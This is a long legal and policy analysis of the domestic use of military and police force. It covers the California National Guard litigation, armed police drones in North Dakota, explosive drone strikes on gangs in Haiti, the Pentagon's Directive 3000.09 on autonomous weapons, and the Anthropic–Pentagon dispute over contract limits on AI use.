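In a separate dispute over who commanded the Guard, Breyer ruled against Trump in June 2025, but the Ninth Circuit's *Newsom v. Trump* (2025) let the president keep control while the case continued. The full appeals court declined to reconsider that decision in October, the Daily Journal reported. On December 10 Breyer again ordered Trump to return the troops to Newsom, according to ILRC's *California Sued Trump Over National Guard Deployment to Los Angeles*. Only about 100 remained by then, government lawyers wrote in a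 later filing (McArthur, Freeman and colleagues, 2026).

The Supreme Court changed the case on December 23, when it refused to let Trump deploy troops in Illinois. The administration had read "regular forces" in section 12406 as civilian agencies such as ICE and the FBI. The law professor Paul Gowder told Smart Cities Dive that the Court's ruling indicated the phrase means the regular military. On that reading, a president who wants to federalize the Guard because he cannot enforce the law must show that the regular military is not enough. Since the Posse Comitatus Act usually bars the regular military from enforcing the law, he would first need an exception to it. A week later the government withdrew its request to keep control of California's troops during the appeal, and the Ninth Circuit (2025) lifted its temporary stay.

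On October 23, 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that Trump's takeover of the California National Guard had probably been illegal. The judges were divided, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*. The majority found that the claim of a rebellion in Los Angeles was not even "a colorable assessment", as the governor's office quoted the opinion in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026). Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, notes that the ruling had little immediate effect because the deployment had ended months earlier. It matters for the next deployment because it confirms that judges can review a president's claim that an emergency exists.

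If Newsom had won every ruling in June 2025, the soldiers would have gone back to his command or stopped doing police work, but CBP, a civilian agency, could have kept filming the same streets with its Predator drones.

### Armed drones on American soil

In early 2013 Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky asked the Obama administration whether a president could order a drone strike on an American citizen inside the United States without a trial. An American drone had already killed a U.S. citizen, the al-Qaeda propagandist Anwar al-Awlaki, in Yemen in 2011.

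Attorney General Eric Holder replied on March 4 that the government had never carried out a drone strike in the United States and did not intend to. He rejected the use of military force against terrorist threats that the police could deal with. But he could imagine "an extraordinary circumstance" in which a president could lawfully order the military to use lethal force at home, and gave Pearl Harbor and the attacks of September 11, 2001, as examples.

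Paul then held the Senate floor for almost 13 hours to delay a vote on John Brennan, the nominee for CIA director. On March 7 Holder wrote in a second letter that the president could not use an armed drone to kill an American "not engaged in combat on American soil".

Holder's answer was narrower than it seems, because he did not define combat. A man firing a rocket at an airliner would presumably qualify, but a man who had only bought the rocket might not. The administration had already defined "imminent" loosely in a Justice Department paper on strikes abroad, leaked that February, which argued that a threat could be imminent without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future.

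The Constitution sets firmer limits. The Fourth Amendment restricts deadly force, and the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take a person's life without due process of law. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), the Supreme Court ruled that the military could not try an Indiana civilian while the civilian courts were open, even in wartime. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), it held that an American whom the military detained as an enemy fighter must have a fair chance to dispute that label before a neutral decision-maker.

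The government's best precedent is *Ex parte Quirin* (1942), which concerned German saboteurs who had landed on American beaches to blow up factories. The Supreme Court let a military commission try them and held that American citizenship did not protect a person who had joined the enemy's forces. But the saboteurs were already in custody and received a trial of some kind, while a person killed by a drone receives neither a trial nor the hearing that *Hamdi* requires for a prisoner.

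No hearing is possible while an attack is under way, and nobody seriously argues that the Air Force would have needed one before shooting down a hijacked plane on September 11. The case is harder when a suspect poses no immediate danger and police could make an arrest. Holder's "no" protects that suspect only if officials correctly decide that he or she is not engaged in combat. Holder did not explain who would make that decision or what evidence they would need, and his letters do not bind later administrations.

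## Armed police drones in North Dakota and Haiti

State legislatures have mostly decided whether police may arm their drones. In 2015, North Dakota became known as the first state to allow armed police drones, through a bill whose sponsor had wanted to ban them.

### How North Dakota's ban shrank

Rick Becker, a Republican state representative from Bismarck, failed in 2013 to pass a package of limits on police drones. In January 2015 he tried again with House Bill 1328, which required police to get a warrant before using a drone to look for evidence and banned all weapons on police drones. Police lobbyists offered amendments and said they would not oppose the bill if the committee accepted them. Northern Public Radio (2015) reported that Becker did not fight the changes because he wanted at least the warrant rule to pass.

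The final law forbids a police agency to authorize a drone "armed with lethal weapons", according to *Weaponized Drones May Fly the Friendly Skies of North Dakota* (Adhikari, 2015). It still allows tear gas, rubber bullets, beanbags, pepper spray and Tasers (*North Dakota Legalizes Armed Police Drones*, New Hampshire Public Radio, 2015). These less-lethal weapons can still kill. Police Tasers killed at least 39 people in the United States in the first eight months of 2015, according to the same story.

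Some legislators thought the national headlines were wrong about the law. Kim Koppelman, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, told colleagues in 2019 that "we did just the opposite" of weaponizing drones, according to the record of the North Dakota Legislature. Koppelman had a point, because the state apparently had no earlier law against arming police drones, so the 2015 law only added a restriction. But legislators had also removed a proposed ban on less-lethal weapons, and a police chief who wanted a drone with pepper spray could reasonably read that as permission.

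Becker told Ferenstein (2015), in *Weaponized Drones Are Now Legal in This State*, that he wanted to "maintain the humanity" in decisions to use weapons on people. In 2017 he proposed extending the ban to less-lethal weapons and letting people sue over violations (North Dakota Legislature, 2017). A speaker at the hearing cited the protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline and argued that any weapons there should be held by people on the ground. Becker tried again in 2019 with a bill that left "weapon" undefined, because legislative staff had warned him that an imperfect definition might leave things out. Neither attempt changed the code, which kept the words "any lethal weapons".

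Other states went further. Illinois bars police from putting firearms, projectiles, chemical irritants or any other weapon, lethal or not, on a drone. Virginia forbids state and local agencies to deploy a "weaponized" drone, with an exception for government sites at Wallops Island. Vermont forbids anyone to equip a drone with a "dangerous or deadly weapon" or to fire a projectile from one. The Illinois wording is the best of these because it clearly covers pepper spray. Judges in Virginia and Vermont would have to decide whether "weaponized" and "dangerous or deadly weapon" cover it.

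### The federal ban

Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 forbids a person to operate a drone armed with a dangerous weapon unless the FAA's administrator authorizes it. The FAA's *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019) warns the general public about attaching guns, bombs, flamethrowers and other dangerous items to drones, and lists a penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation.

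Congress took its definition of a dangerous weapon from the criminal law on weapons in federal buildings. It covers any device or substance that people use to cause death or serious bodily injury, or that could readily do so, except a pocket knife with a blade under two and a half inches. The definition does not distinguish lethal weapons from less-lethal ones. A beanbag round can fracture a skull, so a drone that fires them probably needs the FAA's permission even in North Dakota. It is less clear whether a drone that uses pepper spray needs permission, because pepper spray rarely causes serious injury.

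It is also unclear whether the ban reaches police. Section 363 applies to a "person" but does not define the word. The main federal aviation statute defines it to include government authorities, but that definition covers only the statute's own provisions, and Congress passed section 363 separately. Courts usually presume that "person" excludes the federal government and the states unless Congress indicates otherwise. They are less willing to exempt cities, so a state police force has a better argument that it is exempt than a city department does.

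The opposing argument is that Congress is unlikely to have left police out of the permit system it created, because they are the most likely applicants for the FAA's permission. In practice, the FAA can also stop police through the waivers that drone-as-first-responder programs depend on, since few departments would risk losing a waiver to test the meaning of "person".

### Force by an operator who is in no danger

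The Fourth Amendment limits police force whatever weapon officers use. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), a Memphis officer shot Edward Garner, a 15-year-old burglary suspect, in the back of the head as he climbed a fence. The officer was reasonably sure that Garner was unarmed. The U.S. Supreme Court held that police may not kill a suspect just to prevent an escape. It required officers to have probable cause to believe a suspect is dangerous before using deadly force, and to give a warning when possible.

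*Graham v. Connor* (1989) applied the reasonableness test to every kind of force in a stop or arrest, so the test covers pepper spray as well as bullets. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic in Charlotte, North Carolina, felt an insulin reaction coming on and went into a shop for orange juice, but saw a long line and hurried out. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in, and officers injured him while he was in handcuffs. The Court told judges to avoid hindsight and to allow for the split-second decisions officers may have to make.

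Some lower courts took that sympathy for split-second decisions further and adopted a rule of ignoring everything before the moment of threat. In *Barnes v. Felix*, they considered only the two seconds the deputy spent on the car's doorsill, according to Lexipol's *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects 5th Circuit's 'Moment-of-Threat' Rule*. The Supreme Court rejected that rule in 2025, and Justice Kagan wrote that the inquiry into reasonableness "has no time limit", SCOTUSblog reported. The Court did not decide whether an officer who creates the danger can still rely on it to justify a shooting.

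Under these rules, a remote operator, unlike an officer on the street, cannot claim self-defense, because a suspect who shoots at the drone threatens only property. The operator could justify deadly force only by pointing to a danger to someone else. The operator may also have had several minutes to watch, and after *Barnes* a court can ask who decided to send an armed drone, whether anyone warned the suspect, and what would have happened if police had waited.

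However, the operator's safety does not by itself make the force illegal. Courts require police to choose a reasonable option, not the least harmful one. A camera can also mislead the operator, because the picture arrives late and shows only part of the scene. The operator might miss a hostage behind a door or see a surrender too late. These limits are a reason for caution, but a lawyer defending the operator would use them to excuse a mistake.

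The only well-known American precedent involved a ground robot. On July 7, 2016, Micah Johnson killed five police officers in Dallas at the end of a protest march. He then held off police for hours inside a college building, said he wanted to kill more officers and claimed to have planted bombs. Police attached about a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot close to him and detonated the explosive.

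The killing probably met the *Garner* standard because Johnson had just shot officers and was threatening to shoot more. The officers around the building were still in danger, and nobody could know how long the standoff would last, though critics objected that police could have waited because Johnson was cornered and the robot's operator was safe. In 2018, a grand jury declined to charge the officers. Police would not have these grounds for using an explosive against a man with a handgun who has not threatened anyone.

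In 2022 the San Francisco police asked for written permission to use robots in this way, as part of the equipment policy that AB 481 requires. The Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 on November 29 to allow explosives on robots as a last resort. After protests, the supervisors reversed the decision a week later.

Less-lethal weapons create a different problem, because officers will use them more often. In *Bryan v. MacPherson* (2010), a federal appeals court found that a California officer had used excessive force by firing a Taser at an unarmed driver. The driver had stepped out of his car, angry with himself over a seat belt ticket, and was standing at least 15 feet away. The court still granted the officer qualified immunity. A drone would make this mistake easier, since it can hover over someone who is shouting but not threatening anyone.

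Schools are now the main American market for drones that carry such weapons. Campus Guardian Angel, a Texas company, stores small drones inside school buildings. If a gunman attacks, its remote pilots can fly them down the corridors to distract him, spray him with a pepper irritant or crash into him. In 2025 Florida funded trials in three school districts.

Using pepper spray on a gunman who is shooting at children would be reasonable under any reading of *Graham*. The legal risk is that a pilot sprays the wrong teenager after a mistaken report. The Fourth Amendment does not normally bind private companies, but it probably would bind one that used force on students under a contract with a public school. Section 363 may not help a student who is sprayed by mistake, because the FAA generally does not regulate flights inside buildings.

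### Explosive drones over Port-au-Prince

Since March 1, 2025, a Haitian government task force has attacked gangs in and around the capital, Port-au-Prince, with small drones that carry explosives. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone until it explodes, according to Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026). Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé set up the task force, which combines Haitian police with nearly 200 foreign contractors from Vectus Global. Vectus Global is the company of Erik Prince, who founded the security firm Blackwater.

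A police department in North Dakota could not legally fly the kind of drone used in Haiti. An American firm can help fly one in Haiti because neither the state's law nor section 363 applies there. According to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*, the U.S. ambassador to Haiti confirmed the Haitian government's contract with Vectus, and the State Department licensed the company to export defense services. The U.S. government could therefore restrict the contractors' work by changing or revoking the license.

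The task force operates outside the normal oversight of the Haitian National Police, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*. Fils-Aimé, the police and Vectus did not answer questions from Human Rights Watch, which has published the fullest count of the dead.

Human Rights Watch counted 141 drone operations in Haiti up to January 21, 2026, which killed at least 1,243 people and injured 738. Caribbean Times' *Human rights group says hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including civilians* reported that operations rose from 29 between August and October to 57 between November and late January. Il Post divides the deaths by the strikes and concludes that each drone killed about eight people, compared with usually one in Ukraine. The figure per drone is probably lower, because an operation can involve several drones.

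Human Rights Watch based its totals on attacks reported by organizations working in Haiti, according to its *map showing number of armed drone operations per commune in Haiti* (2026). Its researchers' own interviews were mainly about a single attack. The United Nations does its own count through its human rights office (OHCHR) and its mission in Haiti (BINUH). OHCHR's figures come from its *Situation of human rights in Haiti*, and BINUH's come mostly from its *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026) and later editions.

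| Source | Period | Weapons | Victims outside the gangs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | March 1, 2025 – January 21, 2026 | Drones | 60 killed (17 children), 49 injured |
| OHCHR | March 1, 2025 – January 15, 2026 | Drones and helicopters | 60 killed (13 children), 49 injured |
| BINUH | July – September 2025 | Drones | 18 killed (11 children), 21 injured |
| BINUH | October – December 2025 | Drones and helicopters | 19 killed (1 child), 13 injured |
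| BINUH | January – March 2026 | Drones | 69 killed or injured (5 children) |
| BINUH | April – June 2026 | Drones | 9 killed or injured (6 children) |

The first two rows have identical totals, which suggests that Human Rights Watch and OHCHR drew on some of the same data and so do not independently confirm each other. The quarterly figures add up to 149 bystanders killed or injured in a year. Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026) says that one strike on a gang leader's home killed 69 bystanders, but BINUH's figure of 69 counts everyone outside the gangs whom drones killed or injured in three months.

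Sources disagree on the death toll of even the worst of the documented attacks. On September 20, 2025, drones struck a gang's event in the Simon Pelé neighborhood, where children had gathered for gifts. Human Rights Watch found that ten people outside the gang died, nine of them children aged 3 to 12. BINUH recorded four children killed and nine injured. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group, counted 15 civilians killed, including eight children. Gangs control the area, so investigators cannot easily visit it.

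All these counts depend on deciding who belonged to a gang. If 60 of the 1,243 dead were not gang members, Human Rights Watch's sources treated the other 1,183 as members, or at least did not identify them as anything else. Nobody has published the evidence that each of them was a member. BINUH says that limited access makes it hard to tell how old young victims were. By one estimate, up to half of the gangs' members are children, so the figures may count some children killed in strikes only as gang members.

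### The government's case

The case for the strikes starts with the gangs' violence. Armed violence in Haiti killed more than 16,000 people between January 2022 and October 2025, according to UN figures in the Miami Herald. Gangs control most of Port-au-Prince, and by May 2026 nearly 1.47 million Haitians had fled their homes, according to UN News' *Haiti ramps up the fight against gangs in the capital* (2026). There are too few police to retake gang-held neighborhoods on foot, and the international force that the UN approved in 2025 was slow to arrive. VOI's *UN Human Rights Chief Says Use Of Drones By Haiti May Break* quotes a defense of the government's efforts: "Nothing is perfect, but no one is silent."

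Some evidence suggests that the campaign has helped. BINUH found that gangs could not expand their territory in the capital in late 2025, though it credited security operations in general. The Global Initiative reported that drones forced gang leaders to keep moving and made daytime attacks harder. A clergyman and longtime resident of Haiti told Il Post that drones had helped police capture a strategic post on a mountain near Kenscoff, south of the capital. Gangs had killed 164 civilians in that area in July and August 2026.

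The results are less impressive given the more than 1,200 deaths. By March 2026 the strikes had not killed any major gang leader, according to the Global Initiative. Leaders dug shelters, fortified buildings and surrounded themselves with civilians. The clergyman doubted that police had enough people to hold the neighborhoods they had recently taken. The explosives also endanger the forces that handle them. In August 2025 an unexploded drone went off, killing two Haitian police officers and injuring six others.

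Bystander casualties fell from 69 in the first quarter of 2026 to nine in the second, according to BINUH's *Haiti* (2026). More careful targeting could explain part of the drop, but BINUH's figures do not show whether the number of strikes also fell. Il Post reported in December that attacks had slowed because gangs had left some central neighborhoods. By then, Salvadoran troops, who arrived in late October, were also using explosive drones. The UN-backed force says it flies drones only for reconnaissance.

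### A police operation or a war

Human rights law allows police to kill someone intentionally only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect a life. By that standard, most of the strikes look illegal. Human Rights Watch found no indication from officials that the strikes responded to an immediate threat to life, and a gang member at a party does not usually pose one. The law of armed conflict is more permissive, but it applies only if the fighting amounts to an armed conflict. Lawyers call an armed conflict between a state and a group such as a gang a non-international armed conflict.

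The usual test comes from *Tadić* (1995), a ruling of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It has two conditions:

- **Intensity.** The violence must go well beyond riots and isolated attacks. Courts look at how long the fighting has lasted, what weapons the sides use, how many people it has killed or displaced, and whether the state has sent its army.
- **Organization.** The group must be able to act as a party to a conflict. Signs of this include a command structure, discipline, control of territory, and the ability to plan attacks and negotiate.

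A government cannot settle the question by calling its opponents criminals or by declaring war on them, because the test depends on facts.

Few people dispute the intensity of the violence in Haiti. The disagreement is mainly about how organized Viv Ansanm is, a coalition formed by two rival gang alliances in 2023. The Geneva Academy, a Swiss research institute, explains in *War Watch Episode 4* that it classified the coalition's fight with the state as an armed conflict. Five legal scholars defend that conclusion in the Lieber Institute's *Haiti's Gang Violence and the Armed Conflict Threshold* (2026). They cite the coalition's spokesman and layered leadership, its shared finances and arms supply, and the coordinated attacks it began on February 29, 2024, the day Prime Minister Ariel Henry arrived in Nairobi to sign an agreement for a Kenyan-led force. The attacks helped bring down his government.

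Armed Groups and International Law's *Armed Groups without Armed Conflict* (2025) takes the opposite view and lists Haiti among the places where organized groups operate below the threshold of armed conflict. Evidence of infighting supports this view, because a coalition whose leaders cannot stop battles between gangs may not have much of a command structure. In November 2025, two of the capital's strongest gangs, Grand Ravine and Village de Dieu, fought over an illegal checkpoint. In the second quarter of 2026, clashes between gangs in and near the capital killed 463 people.

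But infighting does not rule out an armed conflict. *Decentralized armed groups* argues that other evidence, such as operational command over armed subunits, can make up for a loose structure. A single large gang might also meet the test alone. The armed conflict reading seems slightly the stronger one for Viv Ansanm's battles with the state, though the case for it was better in early 2024, when the gangs attacked together, than after the clashes of 2026. The reading would not cover every gang in the country.

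The organizations that deal with Haiti have taken different positions, and some have avoided taking one:

| Who | Position |
|---|---|
| OHCHR | Applies human rights law |
| Human Rights Watch | Applies the human rights rules for police |
| Doctors Without Borders | Uses terms such as "battlefield" and "civilian casualties" |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | Has published no classification, but uses terms that fit a situation short of armed conflict |
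| U.S. State Department | Described "full-scale urban warfare" to senators |

The OHCHR report found that some or most of the air operations could be targeted killings, because they seemed to use lethal force deliberately against people chosen beforehand, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti violence kills over 5,500 in ten months, UN says*. The UN has not been entirely consistent, since its envoy to Haiti, Carlos Ruiz Massieu, called for respect for humanitarian law when asked about the drones, Le Relief Haiti reported. In *Haiti*, Amnesty International describes "probable extrajudicial executions" and asks the government to explain which legal framework it is using. The government has defended the strikes as necessary but does not appear to have answered.

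Under the armed conflict reading, soldiers and police could attack gang fighters without waiting for them to threaten anyone, and some civilian deaths would be legal if the attackers had followed the rules on distinction and proportionality. But the label "gang member" would still be too broad for choosing targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross limits status-based attacks to people whose continuous role is to fight, and other people lose protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The Lieber Institute scholars cite estimates that Viv Ansanm has 12,000 to 20,000 members, of whom at least 3,000 are heavily armed.

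The attack in Simon Pelé would be hard to defend under either body of law. Human rights law would forbid it unless somebody at the event was about to kill someone. In an armed conflict, a gang commander there could have been a lawful target, but the attackers would still have had to consider the children who had come for gifts. A pilot who watches live video until the explosion has less excuse for failing to notice a crowd than someone firing artillery from miles away.

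If it was a war crime, Haiti would have to investigate it as one. By the end of 2025, BINUH had no information that the authorities had opened an investigation into any deaths from these operations. The Haitian state remains responsible for what its contractors do. The contractors could also face prosecution, but the International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction for now because Haiti never ratified its treaty. Any case against them would probably have to begin in a Haitian court or in another country, such as the one that licensed their employer.

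## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

A human pilot steers each explosive drone over Port-au-Prince to its target. The main American rules on weapons whose software can choose a target are in Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with a revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

The directive classifies weapons by how much the operator decides, sets design and testing standards, and requires senior officials to approve some weapons before troops can use them. It does not ban any category of weapon, so those officials could approve even one that seeks out and attacks people without an operator, if they concluded that it met the standards and complied with the law of armed conflict.

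Only the Defense Department has to follow the directive. It does not bind Customs and Border Protection, any police force, or the CIA, which has flown its own armed drones. A police department that bought a drone able to pick its own targets would not violate the directive, although the Fourth Amendment and state law would limit how it could use the drone.

### Three kinds of weapon

The classification depends mainly on who selects the target. In the directive, selection means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets to attack.

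| Kind of weapon | Who selects the target | Can the operator stop it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Not always | A homing missile fired at one chosen vehicle |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The software | Yes, by design | The Phalanx gun on Navy ships, which shoots at incoming missiles |
| Other autonomous | The software | Not necessarily | Israel's Harpy drone, which finds and attacks radar transmitters |

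A semi-autonomous weapon can lose contact with its operator and still strike. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones. Operators chose the targets on their screens, but the drones could continue without a radio signal, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify possible targets, show them to the operator and determine when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to attack. If the software labels a truck "hostile" and the operator approves the attack one second later, the weapon is still semi-autonomous, and the label counts as information. In an autonomous weapon, the same label can trigger an attack without an operator's approval.

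The same drone can fit more than one category. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as supervised by an operator who can intervene, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack. Just Security concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because a military chooses to let it act alone.

The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon skip the senior reviews only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" as an autonomous weapon. A drone with an autonomous mode for emergencies therefore needs the reviews even if crews normally leave the mode off. But because the rule depends on intent, the Army could buy a drone with a built-in autonomous mode, declare that it does not intend to use the mode, and avoid the reviews. Using the mode later would require approval, but turning it on might take only a change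 in the settings.

### Weapons and software outside the directive

The directive excludes cyber weapons, mines, unexploded munitions, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand. It also excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, which matter most for surveillance over cities. A Reaper drone that carries only cameras falls outside the directive, even if software labels people in its video and another aircraft then attacks them. Targeting software at a headquarters, such as the Pentagon's Maven, probably falls outside it too, unless it is part of a weapon system.

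The directive is broader than many state laws on police drones in that it covers non-lethal force. An Army drone that automatically picked out people and pepper-sprayed them would count as an autonomous weapon under the directive. North Dakota's ban on arming police drones with lethal weapons would not cover a police drone with the same equipment.

### What "appropriate" requires

The directive requires every weapon it covers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not define this phrase. The United States told other governments in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

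The standard requires judgment, which is different from control. A commander can exercise judgment before a weapon is active, by choosing where it will operate, for how long and against what, and then have no way to call it back. This can be sensible for a gun that defends a ship, because a sailor may have only seconds to react to a missile and few other things fly toward a ship at that speed. On a city street, however, a judgment made an hour earlier would apply to people the commander had never seen.

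Other parts of the directive make the standard more concrete. Controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and the services must certify that operators have been trained. A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions from the operator. This last rule is more useful than the general standard because a tester can check whether a drone stops at the edge of its assigned area.

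The directive requires verification and validation before troops rely on a weapon. Verification shows whether engineers built the weapon to its specifications, and validation shows whether it does its job in practice. Testers must look for unplanned behavior and include realistic enemies who use countermeasures. After a software change, they must check that the safety features still work.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A single rate could hardly suit both a missile defense gun and a weapon that attacks people, but without any numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether a drone that hits the wrong target once in a hundred attacks would be acceptable.

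### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before fielding, when troops receive it for real use. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the undersecretary for research before development and the undersecretary for acquisition before fielding.

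At the first review, the officials examine the design, including how it limits risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a plan for testing and a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they look for evidence that operators can exercise judgment with the finished weapon, that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, and that engineers can quickly correct unintended behavior. Lawyers must have completed their review by then.

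A modified weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. A drone approved for attacking vehicles in open desert would probably need new reviews before the Army used it in a city. The rule works less well for software that engineers retrain every week. Each update may be small, but after fifty updates the classifier could behave very differently from the approved version.

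Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or mass attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming

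The last three exemptions apply only when the targets are objects. An automatic gun at a base gate that can select people as targets therefore needs both reviews, even if it is purely defensive and a soldier supervises it. This is the directive's strongest protection for people, although readers have to compare different parts of the text to find it.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials can ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the reviews. The directive does not define urgency, set a time limit or require the Pentagon to publish the waiver. A waiver removes only the reviews and the requirements that go with them, so the separate rules on human judgment, testing, legal review and the law of armed conflict still apply. The danger is that the people who check compliance with those rules may work for the service that urgently wants the weapon.

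### A tank formation that scatters

A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. The directive defines this as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a general class of targets or a type, such as one model of tank. Just Security suggests that "any armored vehicle" might be too broad, and the definition already rules it out. The definition does not explain what happens if a group breaks up.

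Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, which raises the question of whether the swarm may hunt them one by one.

The argument for allowing the attack is that the operator selected particular vehicles, say twelve, and they remain selected wherever they go. Otherwise an enemy could make an attack unlawful under the directive just by driving in different directions. This argument works if another drone has kept all twelve in view, because the swarm would then be attacking the same vehicles the operator chose and would still be semi-autonomous.

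It works much less well if nobody has been tracking the tanks. At 40 kilometers an hour, a tank can travel about 13 kilometers in 20 minutes, so the swarm might have to search a circle of roughly 560 square kilometers. When it finds a tank, it may be able to confirm only that the tank is the right model. It would then be looking for a type of target, which does not count as a specific group under the directive. A boundary around the search area limits the damage, but the software still selects every target inside it.

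The best reply relies on the directive's treatment of "fire and forget" missiles, some of which lock onto a target only after launch. The directive counts these missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected targets. It does not require certainty, so if the brigade had good evidence that the area held no other tanks, it could argue that the swarm met the same condition. But a missile's seeker usually searches a small area for a short time, and it is much harder to know what is in 560 square kilometers.

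Without that evidence or continuous tracking, the swarm should stop or ask an operator to select new targets. When the enemy is jamming its radio, the swarm may continue only if the Pentagon has approved it for use as an autonomous weapon. The 2012 directive explicitly required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not select new targets after losing contact. The 2023 version dropped that explicit requirement, but the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon leads to much the same result.

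A swarm that attacked the wrong enemy tank might violate the directive without violating the law of armed conflict, since an enemy tank is normally a lawful target whichever formation it belongs to. Responsibility is harder to assign if the swarm hits something that is not a lawful target, such as a farmer's tractor. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible. The answer should depend on what the commander could foresee. Tanks often scatter under threat, so a commander who launched the swarm without limiting what it could do next would have little excuse.

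### Armed men on a city street

Instead of tanks, the targets could be eight enemy fighters carrying rifles at a city crossroads during an armed conflict. An operator selects them as a group, but by the time the drones arrive, the men have run into side streets and courtyards.

A drone that has kept one of the men in view may follow him around a corner and still count as semi-autonomous. But if he drops his rifle and raises his hands, it would be illegal to attack him. Either the operator must be able to see that he is surrendering and call off the drone, or the software must recognize it. Recognizing surrender is much harder than recognizing a tank, especially if the man is wounded or partly hidden.

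If the drones lose sight of all eight men and search for anyone with a gun, they are looking for a general class of people. Suppose the software never mistakes a phone for a gun, but 12 security guards and shopkeepers in the same streets also carry guns. It marks 20 armed people, and 12 of them, or 60%, are civilians whom the drones may not attack. A better gun detector would not help, because every label is already correct and the mistake is to treat a gun as proof that someone is an enemy fighter.

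The tank example is a poor guide to what drones may do in a city, because a swarm that picks the wrong tank will often still hit a lawful target, but picking the wrong armed man may kill a civilian. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is lawful, and seeing a gun is not enough in a neighborhood where civilians carry guns.

Under the directive, a weapon that hunts people in this way needs both senior reviews because no exemption covers it. It should fail them if it relies on visible guns to identify fighters in a populated city, because the reviewing officials must verify that the design accounts for risks to people who are not targets. But the directive would not prevent the officials from approving it.

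### "Any lawful use"

A company that sells AI to the Pentagon can also limit how the military uses it. MeriTalk reported that the Defense Department awarded AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenAI in 2025. Anthropic did not allow the use of its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. A company that accepted the "any lawful use" language without other limits would therefore rely largely on Pentagon policy to restrict autonomous weapons.

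Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he did not rule out such weapons forever. On surveillance, he warned that AI could combine scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. This warning resembles the aggregation argument in the Baltimore case.

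The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use Claude for either purpose, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. A commander needs to know that a tool will keep working during an operation. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers whose products an adversary could use to sabotage or spy on government systems.

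Anthropic sued in March, and two courts issued different interim rulings, neither of which settled whether the government had acted legally. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco blocked the measures. She found that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism, and noted that the Pentagon could just stop using Claude. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend a designation under a separate law. It gave more weight to the military's need to choose its AI suppliers during an active conflict than to Anthropic's financial losses.

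OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. The published terms forbid using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract referred to the policies in force at the time, so a later change would not loosen the limit. But the 2023 directive requires human judgment over autonomous weapons rather than human control, so it is unclear how much the contract term forbids.

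Where Congress has set no rule, contract limits can restrain the military. This safeguard is fragile because each contract covers only one company's product, and the government can buy from a competitor that does not insist on such limits.

### The order to rewrite the directive

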